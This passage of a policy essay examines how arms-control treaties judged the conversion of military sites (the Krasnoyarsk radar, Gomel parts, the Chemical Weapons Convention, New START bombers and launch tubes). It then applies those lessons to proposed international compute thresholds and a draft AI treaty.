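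Raytheon upgraded the radars at Beale and Fylingdales first. The team at Thule completed its final tests in 2010, about five years later than scheduled in 2000. Paone (2011), in *Team overcomes major challenges to upgrade key radar site*, an article for the US Air Force, reports that the upgrade installed commercial computers and entirely new software but did not change the radiated power. The planning took far longer, but the team assembled the new radar equipment in one 31-hour stretch. From outside, the work would have been about as visible as replacing the chips in a data centre. In January 2011 officials were still considering what to do about the radars in Alaska and Massachusetts.

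Raytheon declared the Thule radar ready for missile defence, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Raytheon Completes Work on Thule Radar*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight* (2016), which is highly critical of the American programme, lists the upgraded radars among the main ground-based sensors for defence against long-range missiles.

One of the engineers told Paone that the upgrade "exploits inherent capabilities of the original radar design". Under the 2000 plan, another radar would steer the interceptors. But the Thule radar did become part of an American missile defence, as the Soviet Union had warned in 1987 that it could, and the United States did not have to replace the antennas.

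## Closing, converting or reusing a site

A state that agrees to give up a forbidden installation rarely wants to demolish everything, because the buildings, roads and power lines cost money and some could be reused. Conversion means altering the installation so that it can serve only a permitted purpose. The other side has to decide how much the owner must destroy before it can trust the result. The United States and the Soviet Union argued about this in 1988 and 1989 over the Krasnoyarsk radar, after spending several years on whether the radar was illegal.

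### An early-warning radar in the wrong place

American intelligence noticed the Krasnoyarsk radar in July 1983. It stood about 740 km inside the Soviet border and faced north-east across thousands of kilometres of Siberia, although Article VI(b) of the ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the periphery of a country's territory, facing outward.

The two sides first discussed it in the SCC that autumn. Gertz (1985), in *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*, described the exchange from a secret American report that officials had leaked to him. The American commissioner, Richard Ellis, told his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, that the radar broke the treaty, and asked for construction to stop until they had settled the matter. Starodubov called the charge "groundless" and said the radar would track objects in space, including manned Soviet spacecraft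 in flight and during landing.

This defence made legal sense because the treaty exempted space-tracking radars, but it didn't fit the site. Ellis answered that a radar in that place, pointing that way, could not observe Soviet manned spacecraft during launch, entry into orbit or landing. The radar also closely resembled others that the Soviet Union had itself identified as early-warning radars, and it filled the last gap in their coverage.

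Some Americans suspected that the radar was meant to guide interceptors defending the missile fields further inland, which would have been worse than a misplaced warning radar. According to the secret report, the same radar on the north-eastern border would have given six more minutes of warning. They thought the Soviet Union might have given up those minutes because it wanted the radar for missile defence.

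The design of the radar counts against this theory. It would reportedly have operated at about 150 MHz, less than a tenth of the frequency of modern ABM radars. Such a low frequency makes tracking less precise and leaves a radar easily blinded by nuclear explosions. In September 1987 the Soviet Union let a group from the US Congress inside. They found empty shells, years from operation, with ordinary windows on most floors, no blast protection and a power supply from outside the site. Anthony Battista, a technical expert in the group, said that if the radar were working it would be an early-warning radar, and not a very good one.

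The Soviet Union most likely chose the Krasnoyarsk site to save money. Michael Krepon gives this account in *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), relying on a book by two former Soviet arms-control experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov. Building at a legal site in the far north, such as Norilsk, would have meant working in brutal weather with no infrastructure. The defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff preferred the cheaper site inland. The claim that the radar was for space tracking was a cover story, though Krepon calls it "not entirely false".

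Soviet officials were more candid in private. On 24 December 1986, Katayev (1986), an arms-control specialist on the Communist Party's central staff, wrote in an internal note that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b), because its antenna faced the country's interior. He mentioned the space-tracking explanation only as one the Americans had been given and were disputing. The government did not publicly admit the contradiction for almost three more years.

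### What the Soviet Union offered

In the meantime, the Soviet position moved in small steps. The table lists the main offers, including one that officials considered in private.

| Date | Proposal | Main things left standing | In return for |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1985 | Stop construction | Everything built so far | A stop to American work at Thule and Fylingdales |
| November 1987 (internal) | Dismantle the equipment | Buildings | No withdrawal from the treaty by either side for ten years |
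| July 1988 | Dismantle the equipment | Buildings | American adherence to the treaty "as signed in 1972" |
| September–October 1988 | Make the site a space research centre | Most of the site, with details open to negotiation | Similar measures at Thule and Fylingdales |
| 27 September 1988 | Remove the transmitting antenna | Receiver and both main buildings | Nothing further recorded |
| May 1989 (reported) | Dismantle the radar completely | No part of the radar | American adherence to the original reading of the treaty |
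| September 1989 | Dismantle the radar completely | No part of the radar | Nothing |

The internal proposal is in *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty* (Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues, 1987), a memorandum that six senior officials signed shortly before a summit in Washington. They noted that the Americans had rejected the Soviet explanations, then complained about Thule and Fylingdales without defending the space-tracking story. They described dismantling the equipment as a "measure of last resort".

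By July 1988 it had become a public offer. The Los Angeles Times article *Tass Corrects Report on Radar Base Offer to U.S.* describes how Tass, the Soviet news agency, first reported in English that Moscow might dismantle the radar. Three days later Tass announced that a translator had left out the words "the equipment of". The omission mattered because dismantling only the equipment would have left the transmitter building, which was more than twenty storeys high.

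The condition that the United States adhere to the ABM Treaty "as signed in 1972" was also awkward. It meant giving up the looser reading that the Reagan administration had adopted in 1985, which would have let it test new kinds of space-based defence. The United States refused to make any concession to get what it saw as a plain violation corrected.

Mikhail Gorbachev proposed the space research centre in a speech in Krasnoyarsk in September 1988, and a month later his government handed the site to the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*, a Soviet official asks, "Why destroy something that can be used to the benefit of the whole world?" The American government called the transfer unsatisfactory. If the antennas stayed, the armed forces could take the station back and use it as an early-warning radar, even after civilian scientists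 had run it for years.

### Two criteria for what had to go

In the same month, Shevardnadze, by then negotiating with Secretary of State Shultz, suggested that experts take an inventory of the site. The Soviet Union would dismantle the elements that were incompatible with the treaty and keep the rest. But the treaty restricted radars and had no clause on whether a concrete wall or a transformer was compatible, so the experts needed another way to decide which parts to dismantle.

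Nitze and Timbie supplied one. They proposed two criteria:

1. The dismantling must end the early-warning capability at Krasnoyarsk.
2. Whatever remained must not shorten the lead time for building an early-warning or ABM radar below the period that the two sides had envisaged in 1972.

They concluded from these that the Soviet Union had to destroy the transmitting and receiving antennas and the buildings that held them. The power supply and various support structures might stay, and experts could discuss those.

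Removing the transmitting antenna would have met the first criterion, because a radar without one gives no warning. The second criterion is why the buildings had to be destroyed.

How much time a country saves by keeping part of a radar site depends on which part it keeps, as a hypothetical construction schedule shows. Suppose the buildings take three years and the antennas and electronics then take two more, while another crew spends one of those years building the power supply. Building the whole radar takes five years. Keeping the power supply saves no time, because it can be built during the other work. Keeping the buildings cuts rebuilding to two years, and most of that work would happen indoors, where satellites could not observe it.

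The second criterion has weaknesses. Nitze and Timbie did not say how many years the negotiators had envisaged in 1972, and the treaty contains no such figure. A state with better construction methods could rebuild faster than in 1972 even on an empty field, and only the owner really knows how long its engineers would need. Still, the criterion gave the experts a question they could discuss part by part.

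### The billion-rouble argument

On 27 September 1988 William Burns, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, explored these ideas over breakfast at a New York hotel with Viktor Karpov, the senior Soviet arms-control diplomat who had made the July offer. Burns's account is in the U.S. State Department's *Burns-Karpov Conversation, 27 September 1988* (1988).

Karpov asked whether removing the transmitting antenna would be enough, since Soviet experts considered the radar useless without it. Burns asked why, in that case, the Soviet Union wanted to keep the receiver. Karpov said that scientists might pair it with a different kind of transmitter for limited space research. This answer somewhat weakened his case, because if another transmitter could make the receiver useful for space research, one might also make it useful for early warning.

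Karpov then gave what was probably the real reason. The Soviet Union had spent "perhaps as much as a billion rubles" on the site, and its leaders wanted to recover what they could. Leonid Brezhnev's government had decided to build the station, and the present leaders were willing to give any assurance that it would have no ABM function, but many people in the Soviet Union opposed dismantling any of it.

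Karpov's argument was a fair description of Soviet politics, and any government that has to close an expensive site will probably hear it at home, although economists would say that only a building's future use should count, not the money already spent on it. The argument also conflicts directly with the lead-time criterion. The parts that cost the most to build are often the ones that take longest to replace, so an owner who saves most of the investment usually also saves most of the time needed to rebuild.

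The promise about ABM functions did not help either, because Article VI(b) applied whether or not anyone meant to guide interceptors with the radar.

Burns's rule of thumb was that restoring the site should take at least as long as building such a facility at Krasnoyarsk from scratch. He doubted that removing the antenna's face from the transmitter building would achieve this, because workers might put the components back "in short order", though he admitted that making such a judgement posed technical problems. He proposed destroying both antenna buildings, which American experts regarded as the only certain solution.

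Finally Karpov suggested that the two governments agree that the radar "would be dismantled" and let technical experts work out later what that meant. Burns refused. Agreeing on the word alone would have left the whole dispute to the experts, after the United States had given up its main complaint.

He said that once the Soviet Union had corrected the violation, what it did with the site was its own affair.

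### Admission and dismantling

A year later, in September 1989, Shevardnadze told the American secretary of state, James Baker, that Krasnoyarsk was an early-warning radar, built there for convenience and to save money, and that the Soviet Union would dismantle it without conditions. He repeated the admission to the Soviet parliament on 23 October. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, he compared the station in size to the Egyptian pyramids and called it an open violation. He also said that the leadership had needed four years to "sort out matters with this station".

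The pressure on Moscow came from outside the SCC. The United States had said it would not conclude a treaty on strategic weapons, which Gorbachev wanted, until the radar came down. Both houses of Congress had voted almost unanimously to call the radar a violation. Many in the Reagan administration had argued for leaving the ABM Treaty over it. If the United States had left, the Soviet Union would have had little reason to demolish the radar.

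In February 1990 the Bush administration reported only that preparations for dismantling might have begun, and a large crane had reportedly reached the site. The administration still applied the lead-time criterion, arguing that enough of the radar had to be eliminated that rebuilding it would take as long as building a new one. In May the Washington Post's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* reported that dismantling had begun, based on evidence only a few days old. This was almost seven years after the radar was first sighted. The delay did little military harm because the radar never provided any warning, but a finished radar would have been working for much of that time.

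### Stored parts at Gomel

Destroying a building does little to enforce a limit if its equipment reappears elsewhere. In early 1987 the Soviet Union took apart several ABM radars at its test range in Central Asia, where they were legal. Later that year, parts of a Flat Twin radar and the empty container of a smaller type, the Pawn Shop, turned up beside an electronics plant at Gomel, in what is now Belarus. Another Pawn Shop container was near Moscow. The Soviet Union said the parts were for civilian use.

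The treaty banned "deployment" of ABM radars outside permitted areas but did not define the word. The Reagan administration charged the Soviet Union with a violation, then sent inspectors at the Soviet side's invitation, which the treaty did not require. In December 1987 they reportedly found the radars in pieces, as the Soviet government had said, but the administration maintained its charge. Sidney Graybeal, the former American SCC commissioner, thought this was wrong. He compared the case to the United States taking one of its test radars back to the Raytheon factory and leaving it there in pieces.

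Graybeal was right about the word, because crated parts cannot detect a missile and a ban on storing them would need to mention storage. But by the standard that the United States applied at Krasnoyarsk, the parts deserved some attention. In 1975 the Soviet Union had moved a Flat Twin from the test range to the Kamchatka peninsula in months, whereas most earlier ABM radars took years to build. A stock of such parts would shorten the lead time for a forbidden defence wherever it was kept, but one incomplete radar and two containers shortened it very little.

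Karpov added the Gomel parts to his offer at the New York breakfast. The Soviet Union destroyed them that winter, and American inspectors confirmed the destruction, although the United States complained that the Soviets had not followed some of the agreed procedures. At the treaty's 1988 review conference, Soviet negotiators had proposed writing rules for dismantling such radars so that the problem would not recur.

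### How the Chemical Weapons Convention handles conversion

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, has detailed rules of this kind. They are relevant here because much of a nerve-agent plant's pipework, power supply and buildings could also serve an ordinary chemical plant, so its owner has a good economic reason to keep the plant. The rules are in *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, an annex to the Convention from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections.

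A state must first close a weapons plant by disconnecting the production equipment, blocking pipes with metal plates called blind flanges, and cutting the road and rail links for heavy transport. It may maintain the plant only for safety and may not replace any process equipment. Inspectors put seals on the equipment to show whether anyone has restarted or removed it. The state then normally destroys the plant.

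A state may instead temporarily use the plant to destroy chemical weapons. The annex explicitly requires that restarting weapons production at the converted plant take at least as long as at a plant that is closed and under maintenance. The state must then also destroy the converted plant, within ten years of the Convention's entry into force.

This is a much easier test than the one Burns proposed. He compared the site with an empty field, while the annex compares it with a complete plant that is switched off. The difference makes sense because the plant will last only a few years and inspectors can enter every part of it while it operates. The United States had no right to inspect anything at Krasnoyarsk, so its assurance had to come from the destruction itself.

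Permanent conversion to civilian production is harder, and the annex sets no reactivation time for it. The owner must destroy all specialised equipment and remove every feature that distinguishes the buildings from ordinary ones. The converted plant may not handle chemicals on the Convention's Schedule 1, which are mostly weapons agents and their closest ingredients, or Schedule 2, which are dangerous but have some commercial uses. It may make other highly toxic chemicals only if the OPCW's Executive Council decides this poses no risk to the Convention.

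The owner must submit its plan for approval, justify the request and explain how it will prevent a "standby" capability to make weapons. For a plant not already in civilian use, the justification must include the state's economic needs, so the procedure allows for Karpov's kind of argument. Inspectors visit within 90 days. The Conference of all member states then decides, on the Council's recommendation, and can attach conditions. If one state objects, the members have up to 90 days to look for a compromise. Work may not start until the owner and the OPCW have signed an agreement on verification.

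For ten years after the conversion, inspectors may enter at any time, see every area and take samples for analysis. The owner also reports each year on activities at the plant. After the ten years, the Council decides what checks should continue.

These rules would have required much the same demolition at Krasnoyarsk. The huge sloping face of an antenna building distinguishes it from a warehouse, and little of the building would be left without it. The physical conditions provide less assurance for a chemical plant, because an ordinary building can be fitted with new specialised equipment later. The long period of access makes up for much of this, provided the Council extends it where necessary.

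### Bolted tubes and capped wires: New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, shows what can go wrong when conversion is cheap and the two sides disagree about whether it has worked. From February 2018, the treaty limited each side to 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, whether or not they were ready for use. A side could remove one from the count by converting it so that it was "incapable" of using nuclear weapons.

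The United States relied heavily on conversion. It converted four launch tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines, 56 in all, by removing the gas generators that push the missile out and bolting the covers shut. It also converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons. According to a Russian letter quoted in TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*, technicians working on the bombers removed a switch that enables nuclear weapons, along with its connection box, fitted a plate to block the switch, took out cable connectors and capped the loose wires.

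According to the Arms Control Association, the United States then reported a total of 800, exactly the limit, and Russia reported 779. If none of the 97 American conversions had counted, the American total would have been 897. Even one failed conversion would have put the United States over the limit.

In October 2018 the Russian foreign ministry repeated that it could not verify the American reductions (TASS, 2018). Russian officials wrote to American lawmakers that since 2015 they had been unable to confirm the Trident conversions, according to *Russia Claims US Violating Treaty Over 'Unverified' B-52 Bombers, Missiles* (2019). The treaty's protocol required each conversion to be done in a way that let the other side confirm the result. Russia argued that it could not confirm that a tube could no longer launch a missile when a shipyard could unbolt the cover and put the gas generator back.

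The United States answered that the treaty required converted launchers to be unable to launch missiles, but did not require the conversion to be irreversible. The protocol listed several methods for submarine tubes, any one of which was enough. For example, an owner could shrink the tube so that no missile would fit, or remove components essential to a launch. If the other side found a procedure ambiguous, the owner had to demonstrate it, which the United States did. Russian inspectors could also return to check that nobody had undone the work. The negotiators had reportedly kept the methods simple partly because Russia had complained about the cost of conversion under the earlier START treaty.

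The American case is better on the wording, because the protocol required a demonstration but did not require it to convince anyone. Russia had the better case on the value of the conversions, and American officials later more or less confirmed it. *After New START* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026) quotes a manager in the Air Force's B-52 programme who called the reversal "relatively easy". The Air Force put the cost at about $4.5 million for some 30 aircraft, or $150,000 each. Before that figure came out, Adam Smith, a Democratic congressman, had said restoring the fleet would cost a great deal. Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot, described the converted bombers as "a hedge against future uncertainty".

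Burns's rule would be of little use here because nobody has built a B-52 since 1962, so the time needed to build one from scratch is not a sensible standard. A more practical test would have been how many weeks a converted bomber needed to become nuclear-capable again and whether the other side would notice in that time. Nuclear-capable B-52Hs carry a pair of prominent antennas on the rear fuselage, which anyone can photograph. But the antennas only mark the aircraft as nuclear-capable, and a photograph of them does not show what a technician has reconnected inside.

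The American argument depended on the inspections that had stopped in 2020. After Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the United States also had trouble verifying Russian conversions. The U.S. State Department (2025) reported that Russia had stopped sending the notifications that had been a principal means of tracking those conversions, and that the United States could not certify Russian compliance.

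### After the treaty ended

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year if the United States did the same, but this would not have restored inspections. NPR's *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have no* (2026) reported that Donald Trump preferred to have experts work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". According to Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*, Russia declared that neither side was bound any longer.

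Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months. After those six months, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), described the two countries as living without arms control. According to Blinova's report for Russian state media, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks. Such an agreement does not limit bombers or launch tubes.

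The United States is therefore free to reverse its conversions. A December 2024 law allows but does not require the Air Force to restore the B-52s now that the treaty has lapsed, and any such work must be finished by the end of 2029. Of the 41 converted aircraft, 30 are in service, ten are in desert storage and one was lost in an accident. The Air Force told TWZ that it could convert the whole fleet if the president ordered it to, but TWZ found no announced plan to do so. Sending submarines out with extra Trident missiles was also under discussion at the time, according to TWZ's *What The Sunset Of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean For America’s*.

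Restoring the 30 bombers would raise the number of nuclear-capable B-52s from 46 to 76, but the effect would at first be smaller than that increase implies. A B-52 can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles, and Scappatura and Tanter put the number assigned to the force at about 500, enough to fill 25 aircraft. The shortage of missiles therefore limits the force more than the capped wires do. A treaty drafter could learn from this to find out which component is scarce before deciding what to convert.

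### A checklist for judging a conversion

The following questions draw on all these cases. A conversion can do well on some of them and still fail.

1. *What can the installation no longer do when the work is finished?* The answer should concern the function that the treaty restricts. Soviet assurances about ABM use missed the point at Krasnoyarsk because the rule covered early warning.

2. *How long would it take to restore that function?* The experts should look for the part that takes longest to replace and ask whether it is gone. Removing something expensive achieves little if a replacement is available within weeks.

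3. *How soon would the other side notice?* The useful warning is the restoration time minus the time that passes before anyone sees the work. If restoration takes two years but the first eighteen months happen indoors, the other side has six months to respond.

4. *Where did the removed parts go?* Destruction in front of inspectors is the clearest answer. If the owner keeps the parts, an agreement should list them and state where they are, which would have avoided most of the argument over Gomel.

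5. *Does the new use need what the owner wants to keep?* A space research centre did not need an early-warning radar, as Burns pointed out. An owner who insists on keeping equipment that the new work hardly uses should have to explain why.

6. *Who can check inside, and until when?* Where inspectors can come and go, more of the site can safely stay. If access might end early, the owner should destroy enough at the start for the conversion to remain credible without it. The American conversions under New START failed on this point.

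7. *Who decides that the conversion is good enough?* If the owner decides, the other side can only complain. If the other side has a veto, it can hold up an adequate conversion for unrelated reasons. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the decision to the member states together, with a time limit on consultations, but two rival governments have no such third party unless they agree on one in advance.

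## Writing a limit on compute: units, baselines and disputes

The ABM Treaty's drafters used the power-aperture product as a single measure of a radar's strength, but it didn't reflect much of what later upgrades improved. Anyone drafting a limit on compute also has to choose a measure, and the main candidates are the FLOP used in a training run, the FLOP/s a site can deliver, the number of chips at the site and the electricity it draws.

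### Four possible units

A cap on FLOP per training run limits how much arithmetic goes into a single model. The developer can work this out in advance. A common approximation is six operations for each parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) and each token (a word or part of a word) of training data:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

DeepSeek-V3, the model that DeepSeek turned into R1, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which puts its training compute at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Outsiders can do this calculation only if the developer publishes both numbers, as DeepSeek did. Inspectors can't tell from outside a building how many FLOP a training run has used, so verifying a treaty limit set in FLOP depends on access to the site or its records.

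Better chips don't affect this count, but better algorithms quickly weaken the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability has fallen threefold each year. At that rate, in about 15 months a lawful run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as good as R1, which took four times as much computation. After four years, a run of the same size would produce a model that would have needed 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start.

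An inspector with a list of a site's chips can check a cap on its FLOP/s by multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed. Replacing old chips with faster ones raises the total, so the upgrade counts against the cap. No rule in the ABM Treaty did this for upgrades to early-warning radars. Better algorithms can still get more out of the same site without raising the total. A chip also has more than one rated speed, because it works faster with less precise numbers. An H100 reaches 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit ones. Scher and colleagues therefore also express capacity as speed multiplied by the number of bits. This measure, which is used in American export controls, gives an H100 almost the same score at both precisions.

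Chips are easy for an inspector to count, and each can carry a serial number. But a cap on their number does not limit their speed. If an owner replaces every chip with one twice as fast, the site's capacity doubles and the count stays the same. SALT I had this problem because it limited the number of launchers, and the Soviet Union put larger missiles in them.

Electrical power is the easiest of the four to estimate from outside, since the utility meters it and large cooling equipment is visible. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use a figure of roughly 1 kW per H100-equivalent. Each generation of chips does more computing per kilowatt, so a fixed power supply would support more computing over time. It is also hard to tell from power use what a site is for, because aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines draw large, steady loads too. Power is therefore more useful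 for finding sites than for defining what they may do.

### The published thresholds

Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals for verifying or limiting AI development. Four set thresholds: the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues; a plan for a "pause button" by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, including Koopmanschap; *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues; and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

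| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring of training above | Cap on a site | Licence or monitoring of a site above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | No figure | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (100 H100s) |
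| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) |

The conversions are rounded and assume 989 trillion FLOP/s per H100, the chip's 16-bit speed. At the 8-bit speed, each cap would allow about half as many chips.

The strictest ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousand times lower than the loosest, which starts at 10²⁷. Developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the lower threshold by mid-2025. The higher threshold is 250 times the compute used to train R1. The gap is wide because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and chose a low figure because setting the limit too high could be disastrous and because they wanted a margin for better algorithms. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made its parties scrap dozens of warships, as a precedent for setting a limit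 below what states already have.

A cap on the size of each site also limits training, because a small site takes a long time to complete a large run. At 40% of rated speed, the largest site that Miotti and colleagues allow would need about eight years to reach the amount of compute at which they ban training. Under Aguirre's figures it would take between nine and ten months, so someone would still have to monitor what the site was doing. Either cap limits training much less if an owner can link several sites.

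Scher and colleagues did a similar calculation for 16 H100s, assuming 8-bit numbers and 50% of rated speed. Such a cluster performs 10²² FLOP in about a week but takes two years to reach 10²⁴. It cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would be unlikely to exceed the limit by accident.

### What the draft treaty would let an owner do

Scher and colleagues published their draft in November 2025. It gives the United States and China the first two seats on an Executive Council, which decides by consensus. It also sets up a Coalition Technical Body to do the daily work, and either country can veto that body's decisions.

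The draft puts no ceiling on how large a declared site may grow. A company could replace every chip in its data centre with a faster one if it gave 14 days' notice of each transfer, got the technical body's approval and kept the register of chips up to date. The Council could limit how many chips the world's factories make in a year, leaving enough to replace old ones and for "modest expansion". Otherwise, the draft mainly restricts use, allowing the site to run existing models but not to train new ones above the threshold. This resembles the ABM Treaty's promise not to give other radars the ability to counter missiles, which was very hard to check from outside. Scher and colleagues instead rely on inspectors and monitoring equipment inside the building.

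The draft's most useful rule on upgrades is probably that if the technical body can't tell what the chips are doing, the owner must switch them off and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. The United States could finish the Thule radar while the two sides argued about it in the SCC, but under this rule an owner whose upgrade defeated the monitoring would lose the use of the hardware. The weak point is the veto, because Washington and Beijing could each block an order to switch off a site in their own country.

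Each country would have 120 days to find every existing cluster larger than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared site. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. Broken and surplus chips would count as working until the technical body certified their destruction, a rule that would have covered the crated radar parts at Gomel. New chips would be monitored from the factory until they were installed in a declared site, and any factory where such monitoring was impossible would have to stop making them.

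Existing models would also stay, partly because anyone can already download many of them. Developers could use up to 10²³ FLOP of further training to modify a model that predates the agreement. Because the cut-off is the day the agreement enters into force, developers would have a strong reason to rush through enormous training runs between signature and that day. The ABM delegations promised to hold back during this period, but the draft contains no similar promise. It also does not specify whether the limit on further training applies to each round or to the total. SALT II avoided the equivalent problem with silos by measuring every enlargement from the original volume.

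### Which clauses have precedents

Scher and colleagues attach a note on precedent to each article. They caution that a precedent shows a clause is feasible, not that it will work.

| Subject | Main rule in the draft | Closest precedent they cite |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chips | Register within 120 days, updated at least every 90 | Ship inventories of 1922; START data on missile locations |
| New production | Tracking from factory to site | INF inspectors at factory gates; nuclear export controls |
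| Use of chips | Continuous monitoring; power off if in doubt | Cameras and seals at nuclear plants; none for powering off |
| National technical means | No interference, no deliberate concealment | ABM Treaty |
| Challenge inspections | Access within 24 hours; at most 20 a year in each country | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Disputes | Acknowledge in 36 hours, explain in 5 days | Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows 10 days |
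| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice; give up or disable all covered clusters | Notice is standard; the surrender of hardware is new |

Several clauses differ from their models in ways that would matter in a dispute. The clause on NTM repeats the ABM Treaty almost word for word, but the draft also defines NTM to include "cyber" capabilities. If one country's intelligence service is inside a data centre's network, an operator who removes it might be accused of interfering with verification. Requiring each side's NTM to respect international law may not help much, since governments disagree about what that law says on spying through computers. The draft also drops the ABM Treaty's sentence protecting "current construction" practices. Data centres have always had roofs and encrypted their traffic, and without that sentence the parties could argue for years about whether these practices are deliberate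 concealment, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over the Minuteman shelters.

The change to challenge inspections is more serious. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. The draft lets an inspection go ahead only if its own Council agrees by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. Both must also agree before the Council can find that either has broken the agreement, so the procedure between them is the same as the SCC's, with deadlines added.

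A country that failed to get an answer could impose sanctions and then take what the draft calls "protective actions", which include sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. The other parties promise not to treat these as aggression. No arms-control treaty in this history gave its parties such permission, and the precedents are mostly actions states have taken, such as the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's uranium enrichment and the 2025 air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites.

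However, the draft deals with erosion better than the older treaties did. The head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, though the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The ABM Treaty had no such mechanism for its figure of three million. The drawback is that an owner can't be sure an upgrade that is lawful this year will be lawful next year.

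### Objections to limiting compute at all

One objection is that governments couldn't enforce the limit. Detection from outside becomes unreliable somewhere below 10,000 H100-equivalents, about 600 times the size of the smallest cluster the draft covers. Scher and colleagues concede that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite hard to find. They would rely on sales records, police powers, interviews and whistleblowers, who would get protection and asylum. Koopmanschap and Barten add that inspectors who track every new chip need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement starts. Hidden chips also wear out or become outdated within a few years. These replies are fairly convincing for a handful of small clusters, but weaker if a government hides chips before the agreement begins.

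Falling compute needs are a harder problem. If the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year, the 16-H100 limit would have to drop below a single H100 within about two and a half years to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible. They propose restricting research into better algorithms and more efficient chips, which they think is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers. The compute limit can't last long without a ban on this research, but such a ban is much harder to verify than one on large data centres. The draft also does little about models that are already dangerous to run. Its drafters judged in August 2025 that no existing model was obviously dangerous to run, but models have advanced since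 then.

Another objection concerns lead time, which the ABM Treaty protected by limiting large radars. The draft treaty leaves the chips and their factories in place. A declared site with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours and complete a run a hundred times larger in a month. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that decommissioning the chips and their supply chain might extend the lead time to a decade or more. They decided against it because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI and because they are optimistic about verification. They mention alternatives, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. The draft would fail Nitze and Timbie's standard for Krasnoyarsk because it leaves almost everything needed to start again.

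Governments may also think AI is too valuable to limit. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They reply that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify this, and that members could keep running today's models and buying chips while non-members could not. This will persuade only people who think the risk of extinction is about that high. The draft treaty allows less intrusive checks at military and intelligence sites and limits foreign inspectors' access to them. This makes the treaty easier to sign, but each side would most expect the other to cheat at secret military data centres.

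Finally, a state could use inspections to steal secrets. A developer planning a run above 10²² FLOP would have to show its training code and data to the technical body, and American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the run in writing. The draft bars inspectors from removing storage devices or data, lets each country reject individual inspectors for a challenge inspection, and includes a promise to protect commercial and state secrets. But another clause requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China without filtering. A French or Indian company would be right to worry about this, because its two most powerful competitors come from the countries that would receive its files.

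The powers to track chips and researchers could also serve an authoritarian government at home. Scher and colleagues argue that uncontrolled development is worse because it might leave a few people in control of a superintelligence. They may be right, but the powers would still carry that risk of domestic abuse.

### Where governments stand

Some governments already use compute thresholds in domestic law. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risks and gives its developer extra duties. The Act does not ban such models or limit data centres.

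Talks between the United States and China have so far dealt with risk and communication. In 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to fire nuclear weapons. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke at the time of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state groups.

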